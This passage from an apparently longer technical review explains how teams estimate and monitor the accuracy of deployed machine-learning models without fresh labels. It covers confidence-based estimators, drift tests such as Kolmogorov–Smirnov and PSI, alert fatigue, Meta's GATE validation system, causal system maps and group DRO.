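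This works because P(y|x), the relation between inputs and answers, has stayed the same. Importance weighting relies on that, and on every kind of live input appearing somewhere in the reference set. In the earlier concept-drift example, the mix of customers didn't change, so every weight would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 96.2% while true accuracy fell to 90.8%.

Other methods use the model's own scores. A classifier usually gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and the highest is its confidence, written c(x). The simplest estimate is the average confidence over m live cases:

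A_live ≈ (1/m) × [c(x₁) + … + c(xₘ)]

Using a model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that 90% of its predictions made with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. If that holds for live data, average confidence must equal accuracy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves a version of this separately for each predicted class, but warns that a model calibrated on one period's labels may not stay calibrated when the data change. Modern neural networks also tend to be overconfident. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that average confidence was higher than accuracy.

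The difference of confidences corrects for this by starting from the known accuracy on the reference set, A_ref, and subtracting any drop in average confidence:

A_live ≈ A_ref − (C_ref − C_live)

Suppose a model was right on 95% of reference cases with an average confidence of 97%, and its average confidence on live cases is 93%. Its estimated live accuracy is 95 − (97 − 93) = 91%, whereas average confidence alone would give 93%. This method works for an overconfident model as long as the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same on live cases as on reference cases.

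Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, is the method that Garg and colleagues introduced. It looks for a threshold t that makes the share of low-confidence reference cases equal to the known error rate:

share of reference cases with c(x) < t = 1 − A_ref

A_live ≈ share of live cases with c(x) ≥ t

If the model made 50 errors on 1,000 reference cases, the team sets the threshold t so that 50 of those cases have confidence below it. If t is 0.7 and 110 of the next 1,000 live cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 89%. This assumes that the number of live cases below t still matches the number of errors, though they needn't be the same cases. Garg and colleagues proved that the numbers match under one kind of change to the data in a simple artificial problem, but showed that another kind makes ATC overestimate accuracy.

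### Why inputs alone can't settle the question

None of these methods can work for every kind of change, because the correct answers can change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a model receives identical inputs on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the answers relate to the inputs as they always have, but by Tuesday the correct answers for some inputs have changed, and the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. Its predictions and confidence scores are the same on both days. Any method that uses only the live inputs and the old labelled cases must therefore give both days the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least 2.5 percentage points on one of them. If the answers reversed completely, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs, that error would be at least 45 points.

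Garg and colleagues prove that, if the classifier could be anything, a team can identify its live accuracy only when the reference data, the live inputs and the team's assumptions together leave just one possible P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Anyone who knew P(y|x) could also build the best possible model, so in general estimating accuracy is as hard as finding that model.

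Ruling out the stranger kinds of change doesn't help much. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a cough affects 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A model that predicts the disease whenever a patient coughs is right 90% of the time, and 26% of patients cough. Some months later, 42% of patients cough. If the disease has spread to 40% of patients and causes the same symptoms as before, the model is still right 90% of the time. If the clinic has instead started to attract more people with coughs, and patients with and without coughs are each as likely to be sick as before, the model is right only 85.5% of the time. Both changes are ordinary, and the clinic can't tell from its record of coughs which one happened.

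Solozobov tested the problem by adding artificial drift to about 590,000 card transactions. A monitor that combined several label-free signals detected the drift in every test where the inputs changed. As expected, it missed the drift whenever the relation between inputs and fraud changed but the inputs didn't. Fraudsters have an incentive to cause this kind of drift, since they try to make their payments look like everyone else's. Solozobov also warns that confidence-based estimates of accuracy are typically too high under concept drift, when teams most need to know that accuracy has fallen.

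### How the estimators do in tests

The estimators can still be useful if their assumptions roughly hold. Researchers can test this by hiding labels they already have. In Garg and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ATC's estimates were out by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the new photographs came from a similar source. Average confidence and importance weighting were out by 6.0 and 6.5 points. ATC did much worse on kinds of object missing from training. In one test it was out by 18 points, and the other two methods were out by about 30.

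*ALSA* (2025) repeats the comparison and finds a similar ranking. On two newly collected sets of small photographs, ATC's estimates were off by 1.3 and 4.6 points, and those from average confidence by 4.8 and 8.0. At least one of the two versions of the paper's own method beat ATC on each set, but both did worse than ATC on artificially corrupted pictures. New methods are still usually compared with the older ones. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), for example, tests new estimators against average confidence, the difference of confidences, ATC and importance weighting.

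An average error of 4.6 points is almost as large as the fall from 95% to 90% accuracy in the earlier example. A team using such an estimator couldn't confidently tell whether its model was still 95% accurate or was making twice as many mistakes.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure to estimate when one class is rare. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that labels every payment genuine is 99% accurate but finds no fraud. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so applying the same correction to all classes can make estimates for the rare ones worse. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects each class separately and can estimate measures such as the share of true cases that the model finds. Across 6,572 test settings, mostly involving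 medical or everyday images, it cut the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for outlining objects in images. MOVAL still learns its corrections from old labelled data, so it too can fail if the relation between confidence and correctness changes.

Most of these tests use images. In a 2026 paper, Leest and colleagues included a pipeline fault, which is closer to the problems that engineers describe. They trained a model to predict which customers of a music streaming service would leave, then created two kinds of change. In the first, more customers really became inactive. In the second, a failed join between data tables replaced the activity figures with zero for a randomly chosen half of the customers. The table gives the average error in estimating F1, the combined score introduced earlier, which runs from 0 to 1.

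| Change | Assuming F1 hasn't changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was excellent when behaviour changed. After the failed join, it was worse than assuming no change, because it treated customers with a false zero like the truly inactive customers in the reference set, who were much more likely to leave. Optimal transport matches each live case to a labelled reference case and copies its label. It assumes that the recorded features have changed but the outcomes haven't, so it did well after the failed join and badly when behaviour changed. When both changes happened at once, both methods were worse than assuming no change.

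This result largely explains why an engineer might not trust such estimates. Engineers worry a lot about pipeline faults, but they would need to know whether a fault had occurred before they could choose the right estimator. Leest and colleagues propose recording changes in the pipeline and reproducing them on labelled data. This generally improved the estimates in their tests, but it requires a team to monitor its pipeline closely enough to know what broke.

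Importance weighting also has difficulty with censored outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues tried to estimate how well a scoring model ranked Monedo's applicants by risk, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Estimates from approved loans alone were off by about 0.12, and reweighting those loans made the error slightly worse. Reweighting cannot account for the kinds of applicants the lender always refused, because the approved loans include none of them. The researchers reduced the error to about 0.01 by including refused applicants, filling in their missing outcomes at random according to existing risk scores, and averaging over many repetitions. They could measure these errors only because Monedo had approved some loans at random.

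### Control groups and what they cost

Teams can deal with censored outcomes directly by leaving a small random group of cases untreated and observing the results. Manapat suggests letting through 5% of the payments that a fraud model would have blocked. In his made-up example, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments because they score above 50, so the company lets 5,000 of those through. Of these, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the model's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 80%.

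A team can also use the same group to estimate how much fraud the model finds. Each payment let through stands for 20, so the 100,000 high-scoring payments contain about 80,000 frauds. If another 10,000 frauds turn up among the payments that scored below 50, the model has flagged about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The team can also train its next model on the payments in this group, giving each a weight of 20, and test any number of new models or thresholds on them.

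In this example, the company lets through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped. With a group of 100 payments instead of 5,000, it would let through only about 80, but the margin of error on its precision estimate would grow from about 1 percentage point to about 8.

Manapat suggests letting payments through more often when their scores are near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very rarely when their scores indicate almost certain fraud. Each payment let through then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of being let through. Letting through few of the likely frauds saves money, but the large weights can make the estimates unstable. If the company lets through one in 10,000 of its highest-scoring payments, each one counts as 10,000. Stripe calculated its estimates from the past 90 days of payments, and they moved sharply when a payment like that entered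 or left the window. The method also assumes that payments are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times, so Manapat advises allowing or blocking the whole session together.

Monedo's random approvals give a rough idea of the cost in lending. At the rates in the data, the 1,967 randomly approved loans included about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. If the average loan is $375, interest is about 17% and the lender loses 50% on default, as Kozodoi and colleagues assume elsewhere, the extra bad loans would cost about $117,000 in missed repayments.

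In focus groups that Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), some teams kept a control group, while others said that regulation or business risk ruled one out. A hospital, for example, would struggle to justify withholding help from patients its model rates as high-risk just to see how many get worse.

### Paying people to label cases

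If a person can work out the right answer straight away, a team can shorten the label delay by paying for labels. It needs to pick live cases at random, because labelling only the suspicious ones would give too low an accuracy. The number of labels depends on the size of the fall it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the standard formula gives

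n = [(1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05]² ≈ 185

At 20 labels a day, that takes a little over nine days. By then, the model in the earlier example would have made about 4,600 extra errors, compared with 7,000 before the first ordinary label arrived. If each label takes five minutes, a reviewer would spend 100 minutes a day on them. Labeling twice as many a day would cut the wait to under five days.

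Smaller falls take far more labels to detect. For a fall from 95% to 94%, the same formula gives about 3,900 labels, which is more than six months' work at 20 a day. Reviewers' mistakes also increase the number of labels needed. If they get 5% of yes-or-no cases wrong at random, a true fall from 95% to 90% looks like a fall from 90.5% to 86%, and the team needs about 370 labels instead of 185. These figures assume that the team tests once, after collecting all the labels. If it runs the same test every day and stops at the first alarm, its false-alarm rate will be higher than 5%. Solozobov points to newer statistical methods that stay valid however often a team tests.

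Unlabelled cases may help teams estimate accuracy when they have only a few labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tests a method that combines 20, 50 or 100 labelled cases with 1,000 unlabelled ones. For the most part, the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, as they would if a team chose live cases to label at random. This seems safer than using unlabelled data with no new labels, because even a few recent labels give some information about whether P(y|x) has changed.

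For many models, hand labelling is probably the most worthwhile of these remedies, because a small team can label 20 cases a day and the result doesn't depend on guessing what kind of change has occurred. It works for a chatbot's answers or the names in a piece of text, but not for loans, because no reviewer can tell from an application whether the applicant will repay. A lender can approve some applications at random, but it still has to wait at least three months before the first borrowers can count as bad.

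## Why do drift alarms so often fail to help?

Teams can see a model's inputs and predictions before the labels arrive, so many run drift detectors. These raise an alert when live data differ too much from a reference set, such as the training data. Practitioners complain that the alerts come too often and that they rarely learn from them what to do. This is partly because a detector testing enough features on enough data will nearly always find some difference. Also, changes in the data are only loosely related to changes in how well the model works.

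### How drift detectors work

Most detectors look at one feature at a time, such as the size of a payment. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the cumulative distribution F(x), which here is the share of payments no larger than x. It compares this share in the reference data and the live data at every value of x and takes the largest gap:

D = largest value of |F_ref(x) − F_live(x)|

If 50% of reference payments were $40 or less and only 44% of live payments are, the gap at $40 is 0.06, so D is at least 0.06. Chance alone produces some gap even when nothing has changed. The test therefore raises an alert only if D is larger than

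D_crit = √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √(1/n_ref + 1/n_live)

Here n_ref and n_live are the numbers of records in the two sets, and α is the false-alarm rate the team accepts. At the usual α of 5%, the first factor is 1.36.

The population stability index (PSI) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence both start by sorting values into bins, such as ten ranges of payment size. Let pᵢ be the share of reference records in bin i and qᵢ the share of live records. The PSI, which is popular in credit scoring, is

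PSI = sum over all bins of (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

It is zero if the shares match and grows as they move apart. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, treats 0.2 as the industry's standard threshold for an alert. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JS = ½ × sum of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ × sum of qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the earlier example, where new customers' share rose from 10% to 40%, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is 0.30, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.09 and the PSI is 0.54. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test adjusts its threshold to the amount of data, but somebody has to choose the threshold for the other two measures.

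### Why there are so many alarms

A company that handles a lot of traffic might compare 100,000 reference records with 100,000 live ones. The second factor in the formula is then √(2/100,000) = 0.0045, and D_crit is about 0.006. If the share of payments of $40 or less rises from 50% to 50.7%, the test raises an alert. With 100 records on each side, the gap would have to exceed 0.19. So the more data a team has, the smaller the changes that trigger alerts, including changes far too small to matter. If payments are split into two bins at $40, the PSI for the change from 50% to 50.7% is about 0.0002, a thousandth of the usual threshold.

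Testing many features causes a separate problem. Suppose a team tests 200 features every day at the 5% level and none of them has changed. It should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day. If the features are independent, the chance of a day with no alarms is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one day in 78 years. If they are correlated, the average is still ten a day, but the alarms cluster on certain days. An engineer who spends ten minutes on each would lose about 50 hours a month to false alarms.

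A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. At 0.05/200 = 0.00025, the team should expect one false alarm every 20 days. But with 100,000 records on each side, the correction raises D_crit only from 0.006 to 0.0095, so the test still flags a shift of one percentage point. The correction removes most alarms caused by chance but leaves most of those caused by tiny real changes. With only 100 records on each side, it raises D_crit to 0.30, and the test would often miss even the jump in new customers from 10% to 40%.

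The PSI has the opposite weakness, since a fixed threshold of 0.2 does not adjust for chance variation. If the reference set is large, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly (number of bins − 1)/(number of live records). With ten bins, that is 0.18 for 50 live records, which is close to the threshold, and 0.009 for 1,000.

Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard income dataset with 14 features. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. With batches of 50 records, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days, and with 100 records it did so on 29. It raised alarms on about 12 days with 150 records, on fewer than two with 200, and on hardly any with larger batches.

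Singh's other results are harder to use. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30, although testing even a single feature at the 5% level should produce false alarms on about 1.5 days in 30. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction cut false alarms substantially, but the tables show the same counts with and without it. The PSI result is more believable because it has a clear statistical explanation.

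### Real changes that do no harm, and harm with no visible change

Suppose a team has eliminated false alarms, so that every alert reflects a real change in the inputs. It still doesn't know whether the model has got worse. If the model's accuracy aᵢ on each group of cases stays the same, the change in overall accuracy is

A_live − A_ref = sum over all groups of (qᵢ − pᵢ) × aᵢ

If accuracy is 98% for established customers and 80% for new ones, as before, a rise in new customers from 10% to 10.7% lowers overall accuracy by 0.007 × 18 = 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra error in 800 cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would flag this shift on 100,000 records. Even a large shift is harmless if the model does equally well on both groups, as in the second row below.

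| Change | D | Jensen–Shannon | PSI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More new customers, model weaker on them | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 96.2% → 90.8% |
| More new customers, model equally good on both groups | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 98% → 98% |
| Same mix of customers, different correct answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.2% → 90.8% |

All three measures give the same values whether the influx of new customers is harmful or harmless, because they use only the inputs. For the same reason, they stay at zero under concept drift if the mix of inputs hasn't changed. The model's predictions don't change in that case either, so monitoring them wouldn't help.

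Hospital data can change without harming a model's performance. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* follows a model that predicts blood-culture results for a year from October 2021. Treatment protocols and the mix of patients changed repeatedly during the pandemic, and the patients included 328 cases of COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. The model's score for ranking patients by risk averaged 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from its original tests. A drift detector monitoring the model's inputs might well have raised alarms for much of that year. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* similarly found that a model's performance on chest X-rays was a poor guide to whether the images had drifted.

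Even when an alert flags a harmful shift, the team still has to work out how to respond, because the detector gives the same alert for causes that need different responses. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, give the example of a shopping site whose records show a sudden drop in page visits from younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of users, in which case the team can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the format of a data table, so the visits still happen but no longer reach the model. Retraining would then fit the model to faulty data.

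### Alert fatigue

Engineers who get many alerts that need no action start to ignore them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. A noisy detector can therefore cause a team to miss useful alerts, in addition to burdening it with false ones.

Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 practitioners who either built monitoring tools or needed them. All 13 thought monitoring the distributions of inputs and outputs was necessary, but they said they had no reliable way to tell whether a drift was a cause for concern. One imagined a midnight call about drift and said that "if there is no drift, I am going to be mad." Another described an app whose data drifted every Saturday and back every Monday because people used it mostly at weekends.

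The interviewees also wanted monitoring systems to suggest actions but leave the decision to people, and in particular not to retrain models automatically. The sample was small, and the interviewees averaged 2.7 years' experience in this kind of work. Kenthapadi worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, and this might have encouraged interest in better tools. It seems less likely to explain the complaints about alerts, which engineers elsewhere have also made.

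Meta had trouble with a much simpler alarm. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company first encouraged engineers to set alerts on completeness, the share of a feature's values that aren't missing. If completeness fell by more than 30%, the on-call engineer got a notification. So many of these were false alarms that engineers silenced them. Some found that adjusting the threshold by hand helped, but it took too much effort, and they eventually gave up on the alerts.

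A 30% fall in completeness is a large change, so oversensitive statistics can't be the whole explanation. The datasets had tens of thousands of features, and bugs outside the model team's control almost always broke some of them. If an unimportant feature goes missing, a model usually predicts about as well as before. For the engineers, then, the alerts were false alarms, even though the data were broken. Shankar and colleagues also cite a 2021 case study of another industrial project, in which most engineering teams ignored data-validation alerts. Those alerts didn't show which rows or columns were at fault.

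### What teams do when an alarm goes off

Leest and colleagues held the seven focus groups mentioned in the previous section with 37 participants from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Most were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Each session lasted about an hour and brought together four to nine people from one organisation around a poster of a machine-learning system. Participants described real incidents, and the researchers asked how each was noticed and how the team found the cause. The researchers then listed everything the teams recorded about their systems.

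| What the team records | Sessions, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Statistics on the model's predictions | 6 |
| Statistics on the features as the model receives them | 5 |
| Actions taken on the predictions | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as how many customers buy | 4 |
| Speed and health of the model service | 3 |
| Statistics on the source data | 2 |
| Graph of which data tables depend on which | 2 |
| Rules for valid feature values | 2 |

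Data faults were the main kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. These faults tend to begin early in the pipeline, in a source table or a failed job, but the teams mostly monitored the end of it, so alarms tended to go off far from the fault. At one online retailer, an engineer noticed that the model was handling far fewer requests than usual and eventually found that a feature from further upstream was empty. At another, a filter had been discarding a quarter of the data, and the team noticed only after a few months.

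Teams mostly trace a symptom back to its cause by hand. Participants in five of the sessions had no overall picture of how data flowed through their system, so they checked one step after another, often including steps that belonged to other teams. A financial-technology team, the only one of the seven that the researchers rated as advanced in its monitoring, spent "a pretty busy two weeks" on one fault. The fault began with a configuration change where the source data came in, and its effects passed through several stages before showing up as an increase in the model's false positives.

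Two teams had pipeline software that automatically graphed their data dependencies. When one team's sample size dropped, it could follow the graph from filter to filter until it found the one responsible. Comparing two incidents can't show how much time a graph saves on average, but the difference is plausible because the graph shows what the team without one had to work out by hand.

The financial-technology team found its metrics difficult because "they naturally go up or down." When there was no fault to find, teams asked people who knew the business. Analysts could often explain a shift by pointing to a marketing campaign or a supply problem. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." No statistical test on the inputs could provide this information, but teams rarely recorded it in a form that software could use, so they had to ask again after each alert.

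That team had also found that retraining could lower performance. The retrained model would adapt to a passing event in the training data, then perform worse once the pattern disappeared. This complicates the case for frequent retraining, which the engineers in the earlier interviews saw as taking care of slow change. A model that retrains daily on recent data adapts quickly to a lasting change, but it also adapts to a one-week promotion that is about to end. Automatically retraining on every drift alert would cause this problem more often, since short-lived events trigger drift detectors.

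Researchers have proposed recording what analysts know in causal graphs, which show which features influence which others, or in scenario models, which describe in advance how an event such as a sale should change the data. Nobody in the focus groups used either in production. The researchers who ran the focus groups relied on what participants told them and didn't inspect their dashboards or incident records. Other companies may well use such methods, but they are unlikely to be common if an advanced team with this exact problem doesn't use them.

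Several of the most striking accounts, including the two-week search and the harmful retraining, come from that single team, so a broader sample helps. In their 2025 survey of 91 practitioners, Naveed and colleagues found that 70% had met problems with live systems. Poor model performance made up 38% of the problems they described, slow responses 25% and infrastructure trouble 14%. Many alarms in a real system therefore have nothing to do with drift. Respondents often used Prometheus and Grafana, which collect and chart measurements such as response times for any kind of software. For drift, they used specialised packages such as Evidently AI and Alibi Detect, or their own scripts. Their drift checks included the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Jensen–Shannon measures.

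Of the respondents, 16% said it took less than a day to find and fix a problem, 44% said one or two days, and 12% said more than a week. These times include both detection and repair, so they don't show how much of the delay came from tracing causes. About 31 people described the challenges of monitoring. Of the challenges they mentioned, 40% involved extra work and cost, including alert fatigue, and 31% involved setting up monitors, including choosing thresholds.

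The survey also asked what respondents wanted from future tools. Automatic set-up of monitors received 19% of the choices, better monitoring of model performance 18%, recommended fixes 12%, and automatic fixes 10%. Explanations of causes received only 7%, less than the focus groups might suggest. Perhaps respondents assumed that a tool would have to identify the cause to recommend the right fix, or perhaps many of them did not yet have enough monitoring to generate many alerts.

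### Combining signals and predicting harm

Teams can get fewer alarms by requiring two signals to change together. The advanced team in the focus groups did this, for example by treating a rise in a feature's missing values as important only if the distribution of predictions also shifted. Suppose each of 200 features has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, and the check on predictions has the same chance, independently of the features. The team would then see about ten false alarms on one day in 20 and none on the other days, instead of about ten every day.

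The second signal is also a rough test of whether a change matters, because a broken feature that the model hardly uses won't move the predictions. But requiring both signals may make the team miss more real faults. If each signal independently catches 80% of faults, requiring both catches 64%. The combination also still raises alarms for events that move both signals, such as a public holiday, and can miss concept drift, which may move neither. The evidence that it works in production is one participant's statement that it gives "a much cleaner signal", which is encouraging but comes without a count of alarms or missed faults.

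A team could more directly alert on the predicted fall in accuracy, by feeding the live mix of cases into the formula above and raising an alarm only if the predicted fall exceeds one percentage point. The rise in new customers from 10% to 10.7% would not trigger an alarm, because the predicted fall is only 0.13 points, but the rise to 40% would, because the predicted fall is 5.4 points. This would prevent most of the trivial alarms that large datasets produce.

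A harm-based alarm's prediction depends on the same assumptions as the label-free accuracy estimates in the previous section. Concept drift breaks those assumptions, and so can a pipeline fault, such as the failed join in the music-streaming test. The alarm is therefore probably best used to rank input shifts, with separate checks for broken data. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found 18 sources that offered ways to detect or measure drift, mostly statistical tests and distances of the kind described here. They still list linking detected shifts to model and business outcomes as an open problem, along with distinguishing real shifts from seasonal patterns and noise.

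### Checking data before the model learns from it

Because so many failures start with broken data, a team can check the data directly. The simplest checks are rules, such as requiring a customer's age to be between 0 and 120 or the share of positive predictions to stay near 5%. Software such as Great Expectations and Deequ lets engineers write these rules and applies them to every new batch of data. Rules like the one for age rarely give false alarms, because an age of −1 is wrong in any season. But they can't catch a wrong value that looks valid, such as a length in the wrong unit, and nobody can write and maintain good rules for 20,000 features by hand.

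After engineers abandoned the completeness alerts, Shankar, Fawaz and their colleagues built GATE, a system for Meta that needs no hand-written rules. It works on daily batches and is meant to stop a model from retraining on corrupted data. For each feature, it calculates six statistics, including completeness, the average, the number of distinct values and how far the distribution has moved since the day before. It then converts each statistic into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is from its recent average. If completeness is normally 98% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a day at 96% has a z-score of −4.

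GATE then uses about a month of history to group features that tend to move together, and averages the size of the z-scores within each group. Many features are near-copies of one another, such as whether someone watched a video for one second, two seconds or five. If each feature were tested separately, one logging error could set off an alarm for each of them. Grouping produces a single anomaly, and an odd value in one feature barely moves the group's average. GATE then compares the day's group averages with those of earlier days and raises an alert if even the most similar days differ greatly from it. A normal Saturday can match earlier Saturdays, which addresses the complaint about weekend drift.

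The researchers tested GATE on about a month of data from each of two Instagram pipelines with more than 20,000 features each. They counted a day as a failure if the model's errors rose, its probabilities became less reliable or the click rate fell, each by more than a set amount. An engineer checked that these days reflected real problems. At a threshold that caught 90% of failures, GATE's precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier automatic method.

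The improvement was 2.9 times on the first pipeline and 1.3 times on the second. The second had failures on 44% to 59% of days, depending on the definition, so even an alarm that went off every day would have been right about half the time, which left little room to improve. The first is more typical of Meta's pipelines, but it had only about five to ten failure days in the month, too few to put much weight on the exact figure. Averaging within groups could also hide a fault in a single important feature, which matters more for a model with 20 features than for one with 20,000. The researchers suggest that a simple completeness check may be better for small pipelines.

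Engineers also used GATE while on call, and the researchers report that it reduced alert fatigue. In one case, engineers had searched for several days without finding out why a pipeline's performance had dropped. Most of the pipeline's more than 10,000 features had something unusual about them. The most anomalous group in GATE's results consisted mostly of audio features, which pointed to a bug in the app's sound. This is some of the best evidence for any of these remedies, because GATE both predicted harm and helped to find a cause in a working pipeline, although the account comes from the people who built it.

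Other validation tools have been tested differently. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) generates data-quality rules from a pipeline's past. It replayed 2,000 sequences of data from Microsoft's production pipelines to see which faults the rules would catch and how often they would raise false alarms. The data were real, but no engineer had to respond to the alerts. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial service that alerts customers to several kinds of drift and had been in production for more than two years. Its long use shows that companies want such a service and that it can run at scale, but not how many alerts led to a useful repair.

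Those gaps are typical. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it only offline or under controlled conditions, and the nine mentioned earlier evaluated it live. The evaluations mostly measured accuracy and speed, and seldom whether engineers' work or the company's results improved.

### Tracing an alarm to its cause

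Finding the cause of a problem was the most frequently reported difficulty in that review, mentioned by 31 sources. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to automate much of the search. A causal system map is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, both inside the system and in the world outside it. In a map for a model that predicts which customers will leave, customers' ages influence how active they are, their activity produces log entries, a data job turns the entries into features, and the features determine the predictions. The map also includes things that can disrupt a step, such as errors in reading the logs or a table that hasn't updated.

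When a variable shifts, the method checks whether its causes have shifted too. Suppose 30% of users are under 30, and 60% of them are active on a given day, compared with 20% of older users. Then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% of all users are active. If the share of under-30s rises to 50%, 40% of users would be active if habits stayed the same. If the logged figure is 40%, the change in ages explains the whole shift, and there is no reason to suspect a fault. If it is 25%, the relation between age and recorded activity must have changed, either because people are behaving differently or because records have gone missing.

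Software can repeat this calculation across the map by replacing one relation at a time with its current version, keeping the others as they were in the reference period, and measuring how much of the shift each replacement explains. An engineer would first use the map to find which part of the system was responsible, and so which team to call. A more detailed map of that part would narrow the search to a particular job or setting. If nothing inside the system explained the shift, the engineer would check the map of outside causes, such as a service outage that had kept customers away.

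The reasoning is sound if the map is right, but a missing arrow can lead a team to blame the wrong cause. In the example, a new product that made people of all ages less active would look like lost records unless the map included it. The method also works best when a team can follow individual records from the source to the final decision, which current tools don't generally support. Somebody has to update the map whenever the system changes. Leest and colleagues present the method as a proposal, which they hadn't yet tested in simulation or in production.

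Teams could adopt simpler parts of the idea now. Two of the focus-group teams already had dependency graphs, which are maps of this kind without the statistics, and common pipeline software can produce them automatically. The financial-technology team also kept a record of every configuration version, but nobody had connected those records to the alerts. Attaching a list of recent changes to each alert would require no causal model and might have shortened that team's two-week search, which ended at a configuration change.

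## Why do teams retrain and patch instead of using methods from robustness research?

Robustness researchers have mostly tried to train models so that changes in the data do less harm. They have published methods for this for more than a decade, yet the engineers in the earlier interviews dealt with change by retraining and writing rules. Benchmark results partly justify that choice, because the special methods have seldom beaten well-tuned ordinary training by much. But teams may not be avoiding the methods for that reason, since in an interview study of how practitioners look for failures, most participants didn't know the research on the subject.

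### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for the model f with the smallest empirical risk, which is the average penalty, or loss, on the training cases:

minimise over f: R_emp(f)

Every case counts equally in training, so a small group of cases has little influence on the result. The training algorithm will produce a model that makes many errors in that group if this slightly improves predictions for all the other cases.

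Distributionally robust optimisation starts from a set U of distributions that the live data might follow. It looks for the model that does best under whichever of them is worst for it:

minimise over f: the largest value of E_Q[L(f(x), y)] over all distributions Q in U

E_Q is the expected loss when cases come from Q. In a common version, called group DRO, the set U contains every possible mixture of some known groups, such as new and established customers. The expected loss on a mixture always lies between the losses on its groups, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. If R₁ to R_K are the average losses on K groups, the problem becomes

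minimise over f: the largest of R₁(f), …, R_K(f)

During training, the algorithm gives more weight to the groups on which the model is doing worst. (Training against deliberate attacks uses a similar formula, with altered inputs in place of groups.)

Suppose a team can choose between two models. Model A is right on 95% of cases in the first group and 70% in the second, while Model B is right on 93% and 80%. Group DRO would favour B because its accuracy on its worst group is higher. If s is the second group's share of cases, overall accuracy in percent is 95 − 25s for A and 93 − 13s for B. The two are equal when s is one sixth.

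| Second group's share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| One sixth | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 40% | 85.0% | 87.8% |

If the share is 10% in the training data, ordinary training favours A. That is the right choice unless the share later rises above one sixth, and nobody knows in advance whether it will. B makes eight more errors than A per thousand cases if the share stays at 10%, and 28 fewer if it rises to 40%. If those are the only two possibilities, B is the better choice when the chance of the rise is above 22%, but few teams could estimate that chance with any confidence.

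Worst-case training still requires a guess, because the team has to choose U. If the team allows for shares between 5% and 15%, the worst case is 15%, where A is better, scoring 91.25% to B's 91.05%. If the team allows for shares up to 40%, B is better in the worst case.

### What each method has to know about the future

In robustness research, a "domain" is a setting that data come from, such as one hospital or one season. In domain generalisation, a team trains a model on labelled data from several domains and hopes it will work in a new one. One approach, invariant learning, is to look for features whose relation to the answer is the same in every training domain.

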